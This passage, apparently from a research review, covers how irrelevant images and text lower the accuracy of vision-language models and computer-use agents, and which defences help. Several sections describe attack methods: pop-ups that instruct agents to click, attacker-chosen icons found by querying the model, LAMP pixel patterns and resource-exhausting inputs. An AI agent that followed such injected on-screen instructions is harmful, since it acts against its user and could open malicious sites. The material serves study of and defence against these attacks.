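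Wang and colleagues also checked whether the irrelevant image's content reaches the language model. A simple classifier could identify the image's category from its visual tokens 74% to 79% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The language model receives clear information about the irrelevant image but fails to filter it out.

Replacing the target image is a different test from adding distractors. Without the target, the model can only guess or rely on general knowledge, so its accuracy is already low before the irrelevant image has any effect. The replacement may also suggest a different answer. If the question asks for the color of a car and the replacement shows another car, a model that describes that car correctly still gets no credit. If the target were also present, the same mistake would mean that the model had failed to use the evidence it was given.

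The 5-point penalty therefore can't be added to or directly compared with the 13.3-point loss from five distractors. Replacement resembles what happens when a system drops the receipt from a full context window and keeps the holiday pictures. The model would then usually have a slightly better chance of guessing the total if it received no pictures.

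## How the effect compares with long irrelevant text in language models

Irrelevant text also lowers the accuracy of language models, and researchers have studied this for longer. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that adding irrelevant sentences to a passage could mislead models answering questions about it. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Freda Shi and colleagues found the same weakness in models solving arithmetic problems. Nelson Liu and colleagues described the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models do worse when the evidence is near the middle of a long input. Later papers call the decline that comes with adding more information to the context "context rot", a name from a 2025 report by Chroma, a database company.

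Text makes it easier to find out why accuracy falls, because researchers can replace any passage with blank space without changing the evidence.

### Length without distraction

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether a long input lowers a model's performance even when nothing in it is distracting. They split short problems into evidence and a question, and put filler between the two. In the simplest task, the evidence lists the values of 50 variables and the model must add three of them. The other problems come from standard tests of school mathematics (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval).

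They also asked the models, in separate requests, to repeat the evidence and the question word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B repeated both perfectly for 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems, about as many as with short inputs, yet its accuracy fell by 24.2%. This resembles in-context corruption in vision-language models. But the test can't rule out every failure to find the evidence, since a model that can copy a passage on request may not use it when solving the problem.

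Du and colleagues first used essays as filler, then spaces. With 30,000 spaces, Llama still lost 48 points on the sums, and Mistral-7B lost 30 on GSM8K. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it.

| Task | Llama, no filler | Loss with 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no filler | Loss with 30,000 masked tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of three variables | 97.0% | 50.0 points | 66.0% | 34.0 points |
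| GSM8K | 86.1% | 19.6 points | 64.5% | 15.1 points |
| MMLU | 62.8% | 21.1 points | 53.8% | 11.8 points |
| HumanEval | 57.3% | 50.0 points | 34.8% | 7.9 points |

Masked tokens receive no attention, so attention dilution can't explain these losses. But the masked tokens still put 30,000 positions between the evidence and the question. Du and colleagues suspect that models handle such distances badly because training biases them toward certain positions.

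Moving the spaces in front of the evidence kept the distance constant, yet Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17. But in this version the model can attend to the spaces again. A test with masked filler in front of the evidence would rule out both explanations and isolate the effect of length more cleanly.

Two of the three commercial models were affected much less. With 30,000 spaces between evidence and question, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K and at most 3.1 on the other tasks, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. The third, Claude, reportedly lost 67.6 points on MMLU, but its figures may not be reliable. Its published results for the sums and for HumanEval are identical at every length, which looks like a copying error.

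The closest visual equivalent is the test with black images, which lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on average. Five black images add at most 6,400 tokens. With 7,500 masked tokens, Llama lost between 3.3 and 35 points depending on the task, and Mistral lost between 4.8 and 11. Blank filler did some harm in both cases, but the models and tasks differ too much to say which is worse. The masked-text results also make it more plausible that the positions distractors still occupy explain some of the answers that stayed wrong after Huynh and colleagues blocked all attention to them.

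### Random text and text written for the question

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compares random distractors with ones made for a particular question. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, takes questions from 11 existing tests and presents each in four versions. One version has no distractor. The others add a random document, a random chat history, or a "hard negative", which is text that a language model writes to resemble the question without helping to answer it. After filtering, each version has 2,766 questions. The table shows some of the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

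| Test | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiHop-RAG (questions about documents) | 84.0% | 81.0% | 82.8% | 33.0% |
| MuSiQue (questions about documents) | 87.3% | 85.0% | 84.9% | 37.4% |
| BBEH-Mini (mixed reasoning) | 70.2% | 66.3% | 58.5% | 35.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 84.4% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 87.7% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
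| TauBench retail (customer service with tools) | 74.8% | 70.4% | 40.0% | 25.2% |

In the two document tests, random text lowered Gemini's score by at most 3 points, while text written for the question lowered it by about 50. In science and mathematics, the kind of text made little difference. So tailoring the distractor to the question can greatly increase its effect, but only in some tasks, probably those in which the model has to pick out the right passage from similar ones.

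A claim about a deliberate attacker needs this kind of comparison, which few image benchmarks make. It still doesn't test an attacker, because nobody selected the hard negatives for their success against the model. Some of them may also be misinformation rather than irrelevant text. The filter removes text that helps the model, so a text that states a wrong answer as fact could pass it.

The headline figure from NoisyBench, a drop of up to 80%, comes from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose average fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with hard negatives. The size of that drop depends partly on the averaging method. Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which one very low score can pull down, and this model's score on the retail test fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. The ordinary mean of the same 11 scores falls from 48.5% to 26.8%, a drop of 45%.

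They also report that random text alone makes models behave worse, and cite Gemini's fall from 94.0% to 60.5% on BBQ, a test of social bias. But their table lists the 60.5% under hard negatives. Gemini scored 90.0% with random documents and 84.0% with random chats.

When distractors were present, answers with longer reasoning were also less accurate. Models attended disproportionately to the distractors, especially when they answered incorrectly.

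### Text makes the reasoning longer, but images don't

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* compares how text and images affect those steps, using Idis, a set of more than 277,000 edited images. Half of the benchmark starts from 4,050 photographs, each showing a single animal, vehicle or musical instrument, which the model has to sort into one of nine classes. An image generator added one to four objects to each photograph, such as a birdcage next to a dog. People checked the 48,600 resulting images and had 367 of them regenerated.

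The other half starts from about 3,150 geometry problems. The researchers put extra figures or handwritten formulas on a blank strip beside the diagram, or inserted true but useless sentences into the question. They tested four open reasoning models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Extra objects and figures lowered accuracy without making the reasoning longer. On the photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 397 tokens with one distractor and 361 with four. Extra sentences in the geometry problems did lengthen the reasoning. The same model wrote 2,558 words with one irrelevant sentence and 3,181 with four, and 89% of the additional words were in sentences that mentioned a distractor.

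| Distractors in geometry problems | Reasoning texts that mention one | Share of words spent on them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 figure | 24.7% | 2.5% |
| 4 figures | 25.6% | 2.5% |
| 1 sentence | 94.6% | 22.8% |
| 4 sentences | 97.3% | 35.7% |

The researchers suggest that the model can easily copy a sentence from the question into its reasoning and then process it again in later steps. A figure changes which features the model picks up from the image, without giving it more to write about. Formulas drawn into the image had much the same effect as figures, so a distractor's effect seems to depend on whether it appears in the image or the prompt, not on whether it consists of words.

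However, some of the difference may come from the number of tokens added. Each extra sentence makes the prompt longer, while the strip beside the diagram stays the same size whether it holds one figure or four, so image tokens make up about 13% of the input either way. Sending the extra figures as separate images would be a fairer test, and closer to a situation where an employee attaches five holiday pictures to a receipt.

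Enlarging a visual distractor reduced accuracy only modestly. In a version of the test that controlled the distractor's size, going from small to large lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 4.6 points, depending on the model. Misleading backgrounds reduced accuracy much more. In Waterbirds, an older test where models distinguish water birds from land birds, accuracy was 14 to 37 points lower when the background suggested the wrong kind.

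A prompt that told the model to find the main object and reason only from its features raised accuracy slightly, by 0.5 to 1.2 points, on the edited photographs. On Waterbirds, accuracy rose 1.8 to 4.0 points on images with misleading backgrounds but only 0.1 to 1.0 points overall.

The written reasoning does show what went wrong. Qwen3-VL's accuracy was close to zero when more than half of the features it named in a photograph belonged to distractors, and above 97% when fewer than a fifth did. Blocking the answer's attention to the distractor features raised accuracy, which suggests that the written features influence the answer, rather than being listed to match an answer the model had already settled on. An operator could thus treat unusually long reasoning as a sign of distracting text, but would have to read the reasoning to notice a distracting image. The geometry results suggest that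 even this would often fail.

### The same questions with extra text or extra images

*Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) adds both distracting images and distracting text to questions from ScienceQA, a set of school science problems. The resulting benchmark, I-ScienceQA, has 8,100 samples in four versions. An image generator made the images, and GPT-3.5 wrote the text, which the benchmark calls hints.

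The table summarizes the 15 models that have scores both with and without distractors. The medians are calculated from the published results.

| Change to the question | Median loss | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An image added where there was none | 1.0 points | loss of 5.9 to gain of 0.6 |
| An image inserted next to the original one | 2.0 points | loss of 4.6 to gain of 6.6 |
| A hint added where there was none | 5.9 points | loss of 9.1 to loss of 0.4 |
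| Text inserted into an existing hint | 2.0 points | loss of 8.3 to loss of 1.0 |

Distractor text does more harm than distractor images when the question has no hint or image of its own. When the distractor is added to an existing hint or image, the median loss is the same for text and images, so Liu and colleagues' conclusion that text generally does more harm holds only in the first case. Only the version that inserts an image next to the original matches a context overflow attack with a target image.

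Some of the hints also make false claims. One tells the model that "The Earth is actually flat" before asking which property matches an object. In a separate analysis of one model, VL-Rethinker, contradictory and misleading hints lowered accuracy by about 3 points each, while irrelevant ones lowered it by 1.3 and non sequiturs had no effect. These figures don't match the main results, which show a larger overall loss for the same model, so they are mainly useful for ranking the types of hint. The ranking suggests that part of the harm comes from what the text claims.

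Some of the image results look odd too. Three models gained more than 6 points with an irrelevant image added, which suggests that something else changed between the two versions, such as the prompt format. Two Qwen2-VL models had exactly the same accuracy with and without an added image. Such ties are unlikely if the image affected any answers, so it would be worth checking that the models received the image.

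Larger models usually lost less, up to a point. With an added image, the loss for InternVL2 shrank from 5.9 points with 1 billion parameters to 1.0 with 8 billion, then rose to 2.0 with 26 billion. InternVL2's training data included ScienceQA questions, which may have made it look more robust than it is.

Reasoning training made little difference to how much the smaller models lost when a hint was added. The reasoning models VL-Rethinker and MM-EUREKA lost 5.8 and 6.7 points, compared with 7.0 for Qwen2.5-VL, a non-reasoning model of the same size. OpenAI's o4-mini, which the results table labels "GPT-4o mini", lost only 0.4 points, but it differs from these models in many other ways.

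Liu and colleagues repeated the test with RealWorldQA, which asks questions about photographs of everyday scenes, and the order reversed. Extra text lowered Qwen2-VL's score by 5.1 points, and an extra image lowered it by 10.2. LLaVA's score fell by 2.1 and 8.6 points, and GPT-4o's fell by about 3 points in both cases. An irrelevant picture may do more harm when the model has to get its answer from another picture, as it does here, whereas many science questions can be answered from the text.

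### Irrelevant text next to the target image

*MoGround* (2026) controls where the evidence is by pairing each question with an image and a caption, only one of which contains the answer. A second model checks this. The distraction rate measures how often a model answers correctly from the image alone but incorrectly with the irrelevant caption added. This rate overstates the net loss of accuracy, because adding a caption also corrects some wrong answers.

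Across seven open models, the rate ranged from 3.4% for InternVL3-8B to 13.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. It always fell when the researchers replaced the caption with another text of the same length, such as another image's caption or the same words in random order. As with the black images, the distractor's content matters more than its token count.

Distraction works in both directions. In a harder set, which draws its text questions from school reading exams, irrelevant captions overturned 0.6% to 5.3% of the correct answers about images, and irrelevant images overturned 0.7% to 8.8% of the correct answers about text. Text was the stronger distractor for two models, and images for most of the others. Models tended to be more easily distracted from the kind of evidence they understood less well, but with only seven models, this pattern may not hold generally.

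The researchers also made the evidence harder to read by shrinking the images. Across all seven models combined, lower accuracy from the image alone went with more distraction by the caption (correlation −0.91). Padding a receipt with clutter until it blurs may therefore also make the model easier to distract with text, even if it can still barely read the total.

Distraction is more frequent when the text is written to mislead. For 125 questions, an annotator wrote captions that mention words from the wrong options but don't answer the question. On these, the seven open models had an average distraction rate of 27.4%, compared with 7.6% on held-out questions from the main set. The two sets contain different questions, so the captions may not account for the whole difference. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 were distracted much less often than the open models, at 9.1% and 11.7%.

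In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave four open models random Wikipedia passages along with yes-or-no questions about images, such as whether an object is present. The passages generally lowered accuracy, and in most tests they also made the models answer "No" more often.

How the prompt introduced the passage sometimes mattered more than the passage itself. On MME, a broad test of perception and reasoning, adding a passage changed 4.3% of Qwen2-VL-7B's answers. When the prompt presented the passage as a caption "possibly related to the image", 42.0% changed. For LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3, the introduction made almost no difference on this test. The introduction is also a false hint that the passage may be relevant, so it is a stronger intervention than irrelevant text alone.

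Wang and colleagues describe the shift with a simple formula. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No" without the passage, and *m<sub>c</sub>* the same difference with it. Then

*m<sub>c</sub>* ≈ *a* × *m*<sub>0</sub> + *b*

For LLaVA on a test of object recognition, *a* was 0.55 and *b* was −1.05. Suppose the question is "Does this receipt include a tip?" and the model starts with a difference of 1.5, which makes "Yes" about 4.5 times as likely as "No". With the passage, the difference becomes 0.55 × 1.5 − 1.05 = −0.225, and the model answers "No". It would still answer "Yes" only if the starting difference were above 1.05/0.55, or about 1.9. *MoGround* similarly found that answers a model had barely preferred before it saw the caption were the most likely to change.

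Competition for attention could produce such a formula, but it doesn't fully explain the results. If the passage takes a share 1 − *a* of the attention, the image's influence is multiplied by *a*, and the passage adds its own push, *b*. A passage that attracts more attention should then usually lower *a* and strengthen the push. But when Wang and colleagues introduced the passage as a caption, *a* fell while *b* stayed about the same.

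In one version of the test, mathematically reversing the shift raised LLaVA's accuracy from 78.0% to 84.6%, close to the 86.1% it scored without a passage. The model had apparently kept most of the visual evidence, and the passage had mainly biased its answer.

### Where the parallel holds and where it fails

The strongest parallel is that irrelevant content, whether text or images, competes with the evidence for attention. Text and visual tokens pass through the same attention mechanism, and distractors of either kind tend to do more harm when they resemble the evidence. Adding blank content of either kind also lowers accuracy, but usually by less.

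Position also matters for both text and images, but the best and worst positions for an image vary more from model to model. Advice about where to put important text therefore doesn't automatically apply to images.

Shrinking has no equivalent in text, because a sentence keeps all its words no matter how much text surrounds it, unless the system cuts it off. Results from language models therefore can't predict how much detail a receipt loses in a crowded picture.

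Images also make it easier to add many tokens without attracting notice. The largest images that Alibaba's service accepts use as many tokens as about 12,000 English words, at the usual estimate of three quarters of a word per token. That much text would look strange in an expense claim, for example. The token count depends on the image's dimensions, not its file size, so even a plain background that compresses to a tiny file can use the maximum number of tokens.

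Irrelevant text is also easier to remove than irrelevant images. A program can search text for keywords, and a model can copy out the relevant sentences exactly. Du and colleagues had Mistral copy out the relevant text and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored without filler. A model can copy the printed words from a receipt in the same way, but only if it reads them correctly. Most photographs can't be copied exactly into words, and a caption can leave out the detail that matters, as captions often did in Visual Haystacks.

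## What a deliberate attacker can add to ordinary clutter

In the NoisyBench tests, text written for a particular question often did far more harm than random text. An attacker can tailor images too, by guessing what will distract the model, querying it to find which distractors work, or using a similar model to compute pixel changes that nobody will notice.

The clearest comparison with random clutter comes from *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), in which an attacker sends queries and adds harmless icons to screenshots. Well-chosen icons misled the most robust models 3.5 to 6.9 times as often as random ones.

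### Ordinary content on a screen

Software agents that operate a computer are exposed to this kind of attack because advertisers and websites control part of what appears on the screen.

Clutter alone does little to stop the best models from finding the right button. In *WinDeskGround* (2026), three specialized models (UGround, UI-TARS and InfiGUI) stayed between 70% and 80% accurate with 12 windows open. Decoys with the same label as the right button also had little effect, as long as the right button was clearly visible. Covering the button lowered accuracy the most, but hiding the target violates the second condition for a context overflow attack.

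Everyday disturbances seem to do more harm on whole tasks. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 207 web and mobile tasks, with and without such disturbances. Claude's own agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and the others used GPT-5.5. An agent passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Even by this lenient measure, the disturbances lowered the agents' success rates by 13.8% to 78.6% in relative terms (a fall from 80% to 69% would count as 13.8%).

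Clutter probably explains only part of this, because the 42 kinds of disturbance include slow loading, covered buttons and controls that behave unexpectedly. OSWorld-Noisy, a test described in *ENVS* (2026), comes closer to testing distraction alone. Its notifications, dialogs and activity in other programs can delay an agent but never make the task impossible.

### Pop-ups that invite a click

Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, tested pop-ups designed to make agents click them. The pop-ups combined a short summary of the user's task, an instruction to click and a fake "OK" button. Agents running on five commercial models of the time clicked the pop-ups in 86% of the steps where they appeared. The share of tasks completed fell by 47%, from an average of about 35% to 18%.

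These pop-ups contain instructions, so they are a form of prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues also tried blank pop-ups to see how much harm the clutter did by itself. The table compares the two kinds of pop-up on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks. Some agents also received numbered labels on the screen elements and a text description of the page.

| Agent and test | Tasks completed without pop-ups | With blank pop-ups | With full pop-ups | Steps with a click on a blank pop-up | On a full pop-up |
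| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo, OSWorld, screenshots only | 18.0% | 16.0% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, OSWorld, with labels | 52.0% | 38.0% | 8.0% | 3.7% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4o, VisualWebArena, with labels | 63.9% | 52.8% | 45.8% | 0.0% | 62.1% |

The text in the pop-ups caused almost all of the clicks, but a smaller share of the failures. On VisualWebArena, the agent completed 8 fewer of its 72 tasks with blank pop-ups and 13 fewer with full ones, so more than half of the loss occurred even without text inviting a click. On OSWorld, blank pop-ups caused between an eighth and a third of the loss. The OSWorld shares are rough because there were only 50 tasks and the agents' choices were partly random.

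Completion rates also understate the danger of clicking a pop-up. The test ignored these clicks and let the agent carry on, but a real pop-up could install malware or open a deceptive site.

Harmless content can mislead agents too. *Caution for the Environment* (2024) tested them with unrelated pop-ups, search results, recommendations and chat messages. According to the summary in *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), both general and specialized agents were susceptible, and better perception alone didn't reliably help.

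*MIRAGE-Bench* also reports that agents are more robust when they receive a text description of the page along with the screenshot. This advantage depends on who writes the description. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on OSWorld, agents with labels clicked the pop-up almost as often as agents without them, but the attacker had also written the pop-up's description. When that description was empty, the click rate fell from 91.8% to 68.1%.

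### How the risk grows over a long task

A small risk at each step adds up. If an agent clicks a pop-up with probability *p* at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one click in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

In one version of Zhang and colleagues' test, with a warning in the prompt at every step, the agent clicked in 10.4% of steps. Over 15 steps, the most the test allowed, the formula gives an 81% chance of at least one click. In the test, this click rate, which looks tolerable for one step, led to at least one click in 44% of tasks. That is lower than 81%, probably because some tasks ended early and the clicks clustered in tasks where the pop-up looked especially relevant.

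Old screenshots can also accumulate as distractors, and in *SeekJudge* they did harm even though nobody had chosen them to mislead the model. An attacker who controls a page the agent visits early might therefore affect many later steps, as long as the agent keeps a screenshot of that page in its history. The pop-up experiments don't measure this effect because they add a new pop-up whenever the screen has room for one.

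### Choosing distractors by querying the model

Yang and colleagues built an attack that uses the target model's mistakes to choose which icons to add to a screenshot. A second vision-language model receives the screenshot and the instruction, then suggests an icon and a place for it. Software finds a similar icon in a large collection of real ones, adds it to the screenshot and tests where the target model clicks. The attack keeps the version that moves the click furthest from the correct button, then repeats the process to add more icons.

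The icons give ordinary safety filters no harmful content to detect. Two rules limit how much an icon may overlap or resemble the correct button. This helps keep the correct answer unchanged, though a somewhat similar icon could still make some instructions ambiguous.

One study tested 19 models on 885 screenshots, selected because two specialized models had found the correct button in the original versions. Icons chosen by the attacker were more effective against every model than random icons in random places, with the same maximum number of icons added per attempt.

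That advantage is hard to translate into an error rate, because a 6.9-fold increase could be a rise from 1% to about 7% or from 10% to 69%. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the chosen icons could overlap the correct button a little, while the random icons could not touch it.

Another result shows more directly that the icons attract clicks. After an attack succeeded, the researchers showed the model the same screenshot again. It clicked one of the added icons in more than 15% of these new trials, compared with less than 1% for random icons. So a chosen distractor can steer the model toward a particular wrong answer, which random clutter rarely does. But even a successful attack often failed to attract the click again. The search for an attack stops as soon as the model misses the button, so in some of the successes the model may have missed by chance.

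In a trial on about 20 screenshots, an early version of the attack failed because the software mostly retrieved icons unrelated to the correct button. In over 95% of attempts, the click barely moved. This agrees with the results from crowded images, where distractors that resembled the target usually did the most harm.

An attacker may not need to query the target model. Yang and colleagues optimized one set of icons against each of two models, then tried both sets on other models. On each of these, the two sets' success rates differed by only about one percentage point, so the choice of model to optimize against mattered little.

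### Invisible changes that affect several images

*LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who can post images online but doesn't know which model will read them, what the question will be or how many other images will be present. The method learns pixel patterns that the attacker can add to any image, changing each color value by at most 12 on a scale from 0 to 255. The main experiments use two such patterns.

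The researchers trained the patterns using 17,000 examples and Mantis-CLIP, an open model for questions about several images. They adjusted only the patterns while keeping the model fixed. Their five aims included making the correct answer less likely and changing the model's internal vectors and attention. They also wanted the patterns to work wherever the altered image appears, so LAMP weakens the connection between an image and its label, such as "Image 1".

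The remaining aim is to spread the effect to clean images. LAMP increases

Σ<sub>*i* clean</sub> Σ<sub>*j* altered</sub> *A<sub>ij</sub>*

averaged over the model's layers and parallel attention calculations. *A<sub>ij</sub>* is the attention that clean token *i* pays to altered token *j*. In other words, the clean images and the question take in more content from the altered images. Ordinary distractors can have a similar effect by accident, but LAMP produces it on purpose.

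The researchers then tested the patterns on seven models and five sets of questions, which involve comparing images, judging their quality and understanding video. The table shows the share of attacks that led to a wrong answer, averaged over the five sets. The earlier attacks also add small pixel changes, but they were not designed for multiple images.

| Model attacked | Best earlier attack | LAMP |
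| --- | --- | --- |
| Mantis-CLIP (used for training) | 51.5% | 71.9% |
| Mantis-SIGLIP | 51.6% | 71.9% |
| Mantis-Idefics2 | 49.2% | 72.4% |
| VILA-1.5 | 56.1% | 76.2% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 58.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 64.4% | 79.9% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 62.5% | 79.4% |
| Average | 56.3% | 75.8% |

LAMP clearly beats the earlier attacks, but the 75.8% is a success rate, not a drop in accuracy. The main results include neither the models' error rates on clean images nor a test with random noise of the same strength. If the figures count errors that the models would have made anyway, they overstate the damage. One reason to suspect this is that LAMP did no better against the model it was trained on than against the others, whereas pixel attacks usually work best on the model used to build them. On NLVR2, where the model judges whether a sentence about two photographs is true and guessing would be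 wrong half the time, LAMP's success rate was 59.7%.

The spreading effect also seems to explain only part of LAMP's success. On one set of questions, versions of LAMP with three of the five aims succeeded 67% to 69% of the time, while the full version succeeded 73% of the time. Using two patterns instead of one helped considerably, but using more than two added little.

A LAMP image looks normal but carries a computed pattern, whereas a holiday picture distracts through its visible contents. LAMP's tests also don't match the definition of a context overflow attack, because the altered images are usually part of the evidence. For the question "Is it snowing in all images?", for example, every image matters. A closer test would leave the receipt clean, apply the pattern only to the holiday pictures, and compare the results with those for the unaltered pictures to show how much the pattern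 adds to ordinary distraction.

### Attacks that make the model write too much

Some attackers want to waste the operator's computing resources rather than cause a wrong answer, so they make the model write longer answers, which take more time and energy. Ordinary visual distractors didn't lengthen answers in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*.

*VLMInferSlow* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that queries the model repeatedly to find tiny pixel changes to one image. The search favors changes that lengthen the answer, make the model less likely to stop and make its next token less predictable. The attacker doesn't need a copy of the model, but measuring the last two effects requires the service to reveal the probabilities of possible next tokens. The search takes 500 rounds of queries per image.

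*Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization* (Ni, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes JPPO, an attack that changes both the image and the user's prompt. To prepare the input, the attacker needs a copy of the model or a similar model. The attacker also needs control over the question, which a context overflow attacker doesn't have.

The table shows how much each attack multiplied the victim's costs when the models described photographs from COCO.

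| Attack and model | Length of answer | Response time | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VLMInferSlow, Florence | 1.5× | 1.4× | 1.5× |
| VLMInferSlow, Flamingo | 2.3× | 2.1× | 2.2× |
| JPPO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.5× | 5.2× | 5.8× |
| JPPO, BLIP-2 | 44.6× | 46.6× | 34.5× |

For Qwen2.5-VL, JPPO raised the average response time from 4.6 to 24.0 seconds. The factors for BLIP-2 are very large partly because its normal answers average only eight words. Ni and colleagues stopped every answer at 512 tokens, so the delay might be longer on a service with a higher limit.

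Random changes did much less in most cases. Random noise as strong as JPPO's left Qwen2.5-VL's response time almost unchanged. A neutral 200-word prompt, the longest JPPO may use, multiplied response times by at most 2.4 on any model. VLMInferSlow's advantage varies more. On BLIP, an older model, ordinary JPEG compression lengthened answers by 29%, and VLMInferSlow lengthened them by 72%. On Flamingo, compression shortened answers by 8%, while the attack lengthened them by 128%.

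The two kinds of attack also harm different people. A context overflow attack can leave the user with a wrong total that may go unnoticed. JPPO's answers stay fairly useful (GPT-5.5 rated them 3.4 out of 5, against 4.1 for normal answers), but they slow the service down for everyone. Ni and colleagues simulated a service with four copies of Qwen2.5-VL that were busy 80% of the time with ordinary requests. The queue became overloaded once attacks made up about 4% to 6% of requests. Padding an image, by contrast, adds only to the computation needed to process the input.

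However, preparing one JPPO input for Qwen2.5-VL took an average of 56 minutes on a single graphics card, while each use added about 18 seconds to the victim's computing time. The attacker would have to send the same input about 186 times before the victim's extra computing time exceeded the preparation time. But a service can store its answer to a repeated input and return it with almost no computation. In the simulated service, doing this for 35% to 50% of the attack requests was enough to prevent the overload. If the service charges by usage, the attacker also pays for the long answers.

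Ni and colleagues sent 500 prepared inputs to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a recent commercial model, and the median answer was only 7% longer than normal. About 19% of the answers were more than 20% longer, though some of that may be ordinary variation between answers.

### How realistic the threat is

Visible clutter is easy to notice in a single upload. A person reviewing an expense claim will probably wonder why it includes a picture of a cat, and can ask for the receipt again. Distractors are much harder to spot when software retrieves web pages or searches a document of several hundred pages, because often nobody looks at everything the model receives. Even a careful reviewer would miss invisible pixel changes.

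The strongest attacks assume knowledge that the attacker may not have. Yang and colleagues' method uses the exact instruction and the position of the correct button. Someone who places an advertisement on a public page usually has to guess the user's task from the screen. When Zhang and colleagues tested attacks under this condition, the click rate fell from 93% to 54% for GPT-4 Turbo with screenshots only, from 92% to 34% with labels, and from 62% to 8% for GPT-4o on VisualWebArena.

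An employee who files an expense claim is in a better position, because the company's software probably sends the model the same question about every receipt, and the employee can prepare distractors for it in advance. But the employee gains only if the model reads a higher total, and a distractor that only lowers accuracy could just as easily produce a lower one. A second receipt for a larger amount might push the error upward, but it could also make the question ambiguous, and it would give the reviewer an obvious reason to ask about it. The task is easier for an attacker who wants any kind of failure, such as a competitor who wants an agent to give up on a purchase.

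It's also unclear how well these attacks work on current commercial models. LAMP's results come from older models, and the pop-up tests used models from 2024. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost accuracy in *RealGUINoise*, but the disturbances in that test weren't chosen to cause harm.

The papers on LAMP, JPPO and the pop-up attack describe only experiments, and none reports a real incident in which someone used irrelevant images to mislead a deployed system.

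## Which defences restore accuracy

In tests with randomly drawn distractors, the best defence is to remove the irrelevant images before the model answers. This works only if the system keeps the image that contains the evidence. Other defences discard individual visual tokens or change the model.

### Limits on size and number

A limit on image size protects the operator's budget, but it doesn't protect accuracy if the software enforces it by shrinking images. On Claude's standard tier, shrinking the crowded canvas cuts the receipt from 1,521 visual tokens to 95. To help accuracy, the software would have to reject the canvas and ask for a picture of the receipt alone.

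A limit on the number of images works better, if it is low. In tests by Huynh and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL lost 13.1 points of average accuracy with five distractors, 7.5 with three and 3.7 with one. A limit of two images would thus have prevented most of the loss, whereas a limit of ten would have prevented none of it. A low limit also blocks people who have a good reason to send more images. An expense system can ask for one receipt per upload, but a program that searches a document collection can't work with one image at a time.

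### Cropping and tiling

Cropping reverses the effect of padding. If software cuts the receipt out of the original canvas and sends only that part, the receipt is 1,092 pixels wide again and gets all 1,521 tokens. The crop has to come from the original file because enlarging the shrunken copy doesn't restore lost detail.

Someone or something has to choose the region. Vohra and Xu avoided this choice by sending overlapping tiles of the whole photograph, which raised accuracy in their tests. Tiles can't leave out the target, but they add four or nine images to each question and keep all the clutter.

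Some newer models can crop and enlarge parts of an image while they reason. This can use fewer tokens than a full set of tiles and removes more clutter. However, the model usually picks the region from the shrunken overview, where a decoy may look as promising as the receipt, so it may enlarge the decoy instead.

### One call per image

An operator can also send each image in a separate request and combine the results. Distractors then can't interfere with how the model reads the target, because the two are never in the same context.

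The caption baseline in Visual Haystacks works like this, but it is slow and writes its captions without using the question. Wu and colleagues report that answering a question about 100 photographs can take more than three minutes, and that 1,000 detailed captions would not fit in the 128,000-token context window of the language model they used.

Including the question in each request should produce more relevant answers than requesting general captions. Huynh and colleagues wrote a suitable prompt to keep images that could answer a question out of their set of distractors. The model receives one image and must reply with only "yes" or "no" to whether it contains any of the objects in question or could support an answer by itself. An operator could use the same prompt to find the images worth keeping, though a second receipt would pass this filter as easily as the first.

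Checking six images separately and then sending the chosen one again moderately increases the number of tokens processed, because the model processes seven images instead of six, plus the repeated text. The attention computation shrinks, though, because six images of 1,280 tokens form about 59 million token pairs in one request but 9.8 million in six separate requests.

Questions that need several images require another step. To add up two receipts, for example, software could ask the model for each total in a separate request, then add the two totals.

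### The retrieval system from Visual Haystacks

Separate calls become impractical with thousands of images. For such collections, Wu and colleagues built MIRAGE, a model with its own relevance filter (it has no connection to the agent benchmark MIRAGE-Bench). It processes a question in four steps:

1. A vision encoder turns each image into 576 vectors.
2. A small network with 32 learned query vectors collects information from those 576 and produces 32 visual tokens, an 18-fold reduction.
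3. The filter compares these tokens with the question and gives the image a relevance score between 0 and 1.
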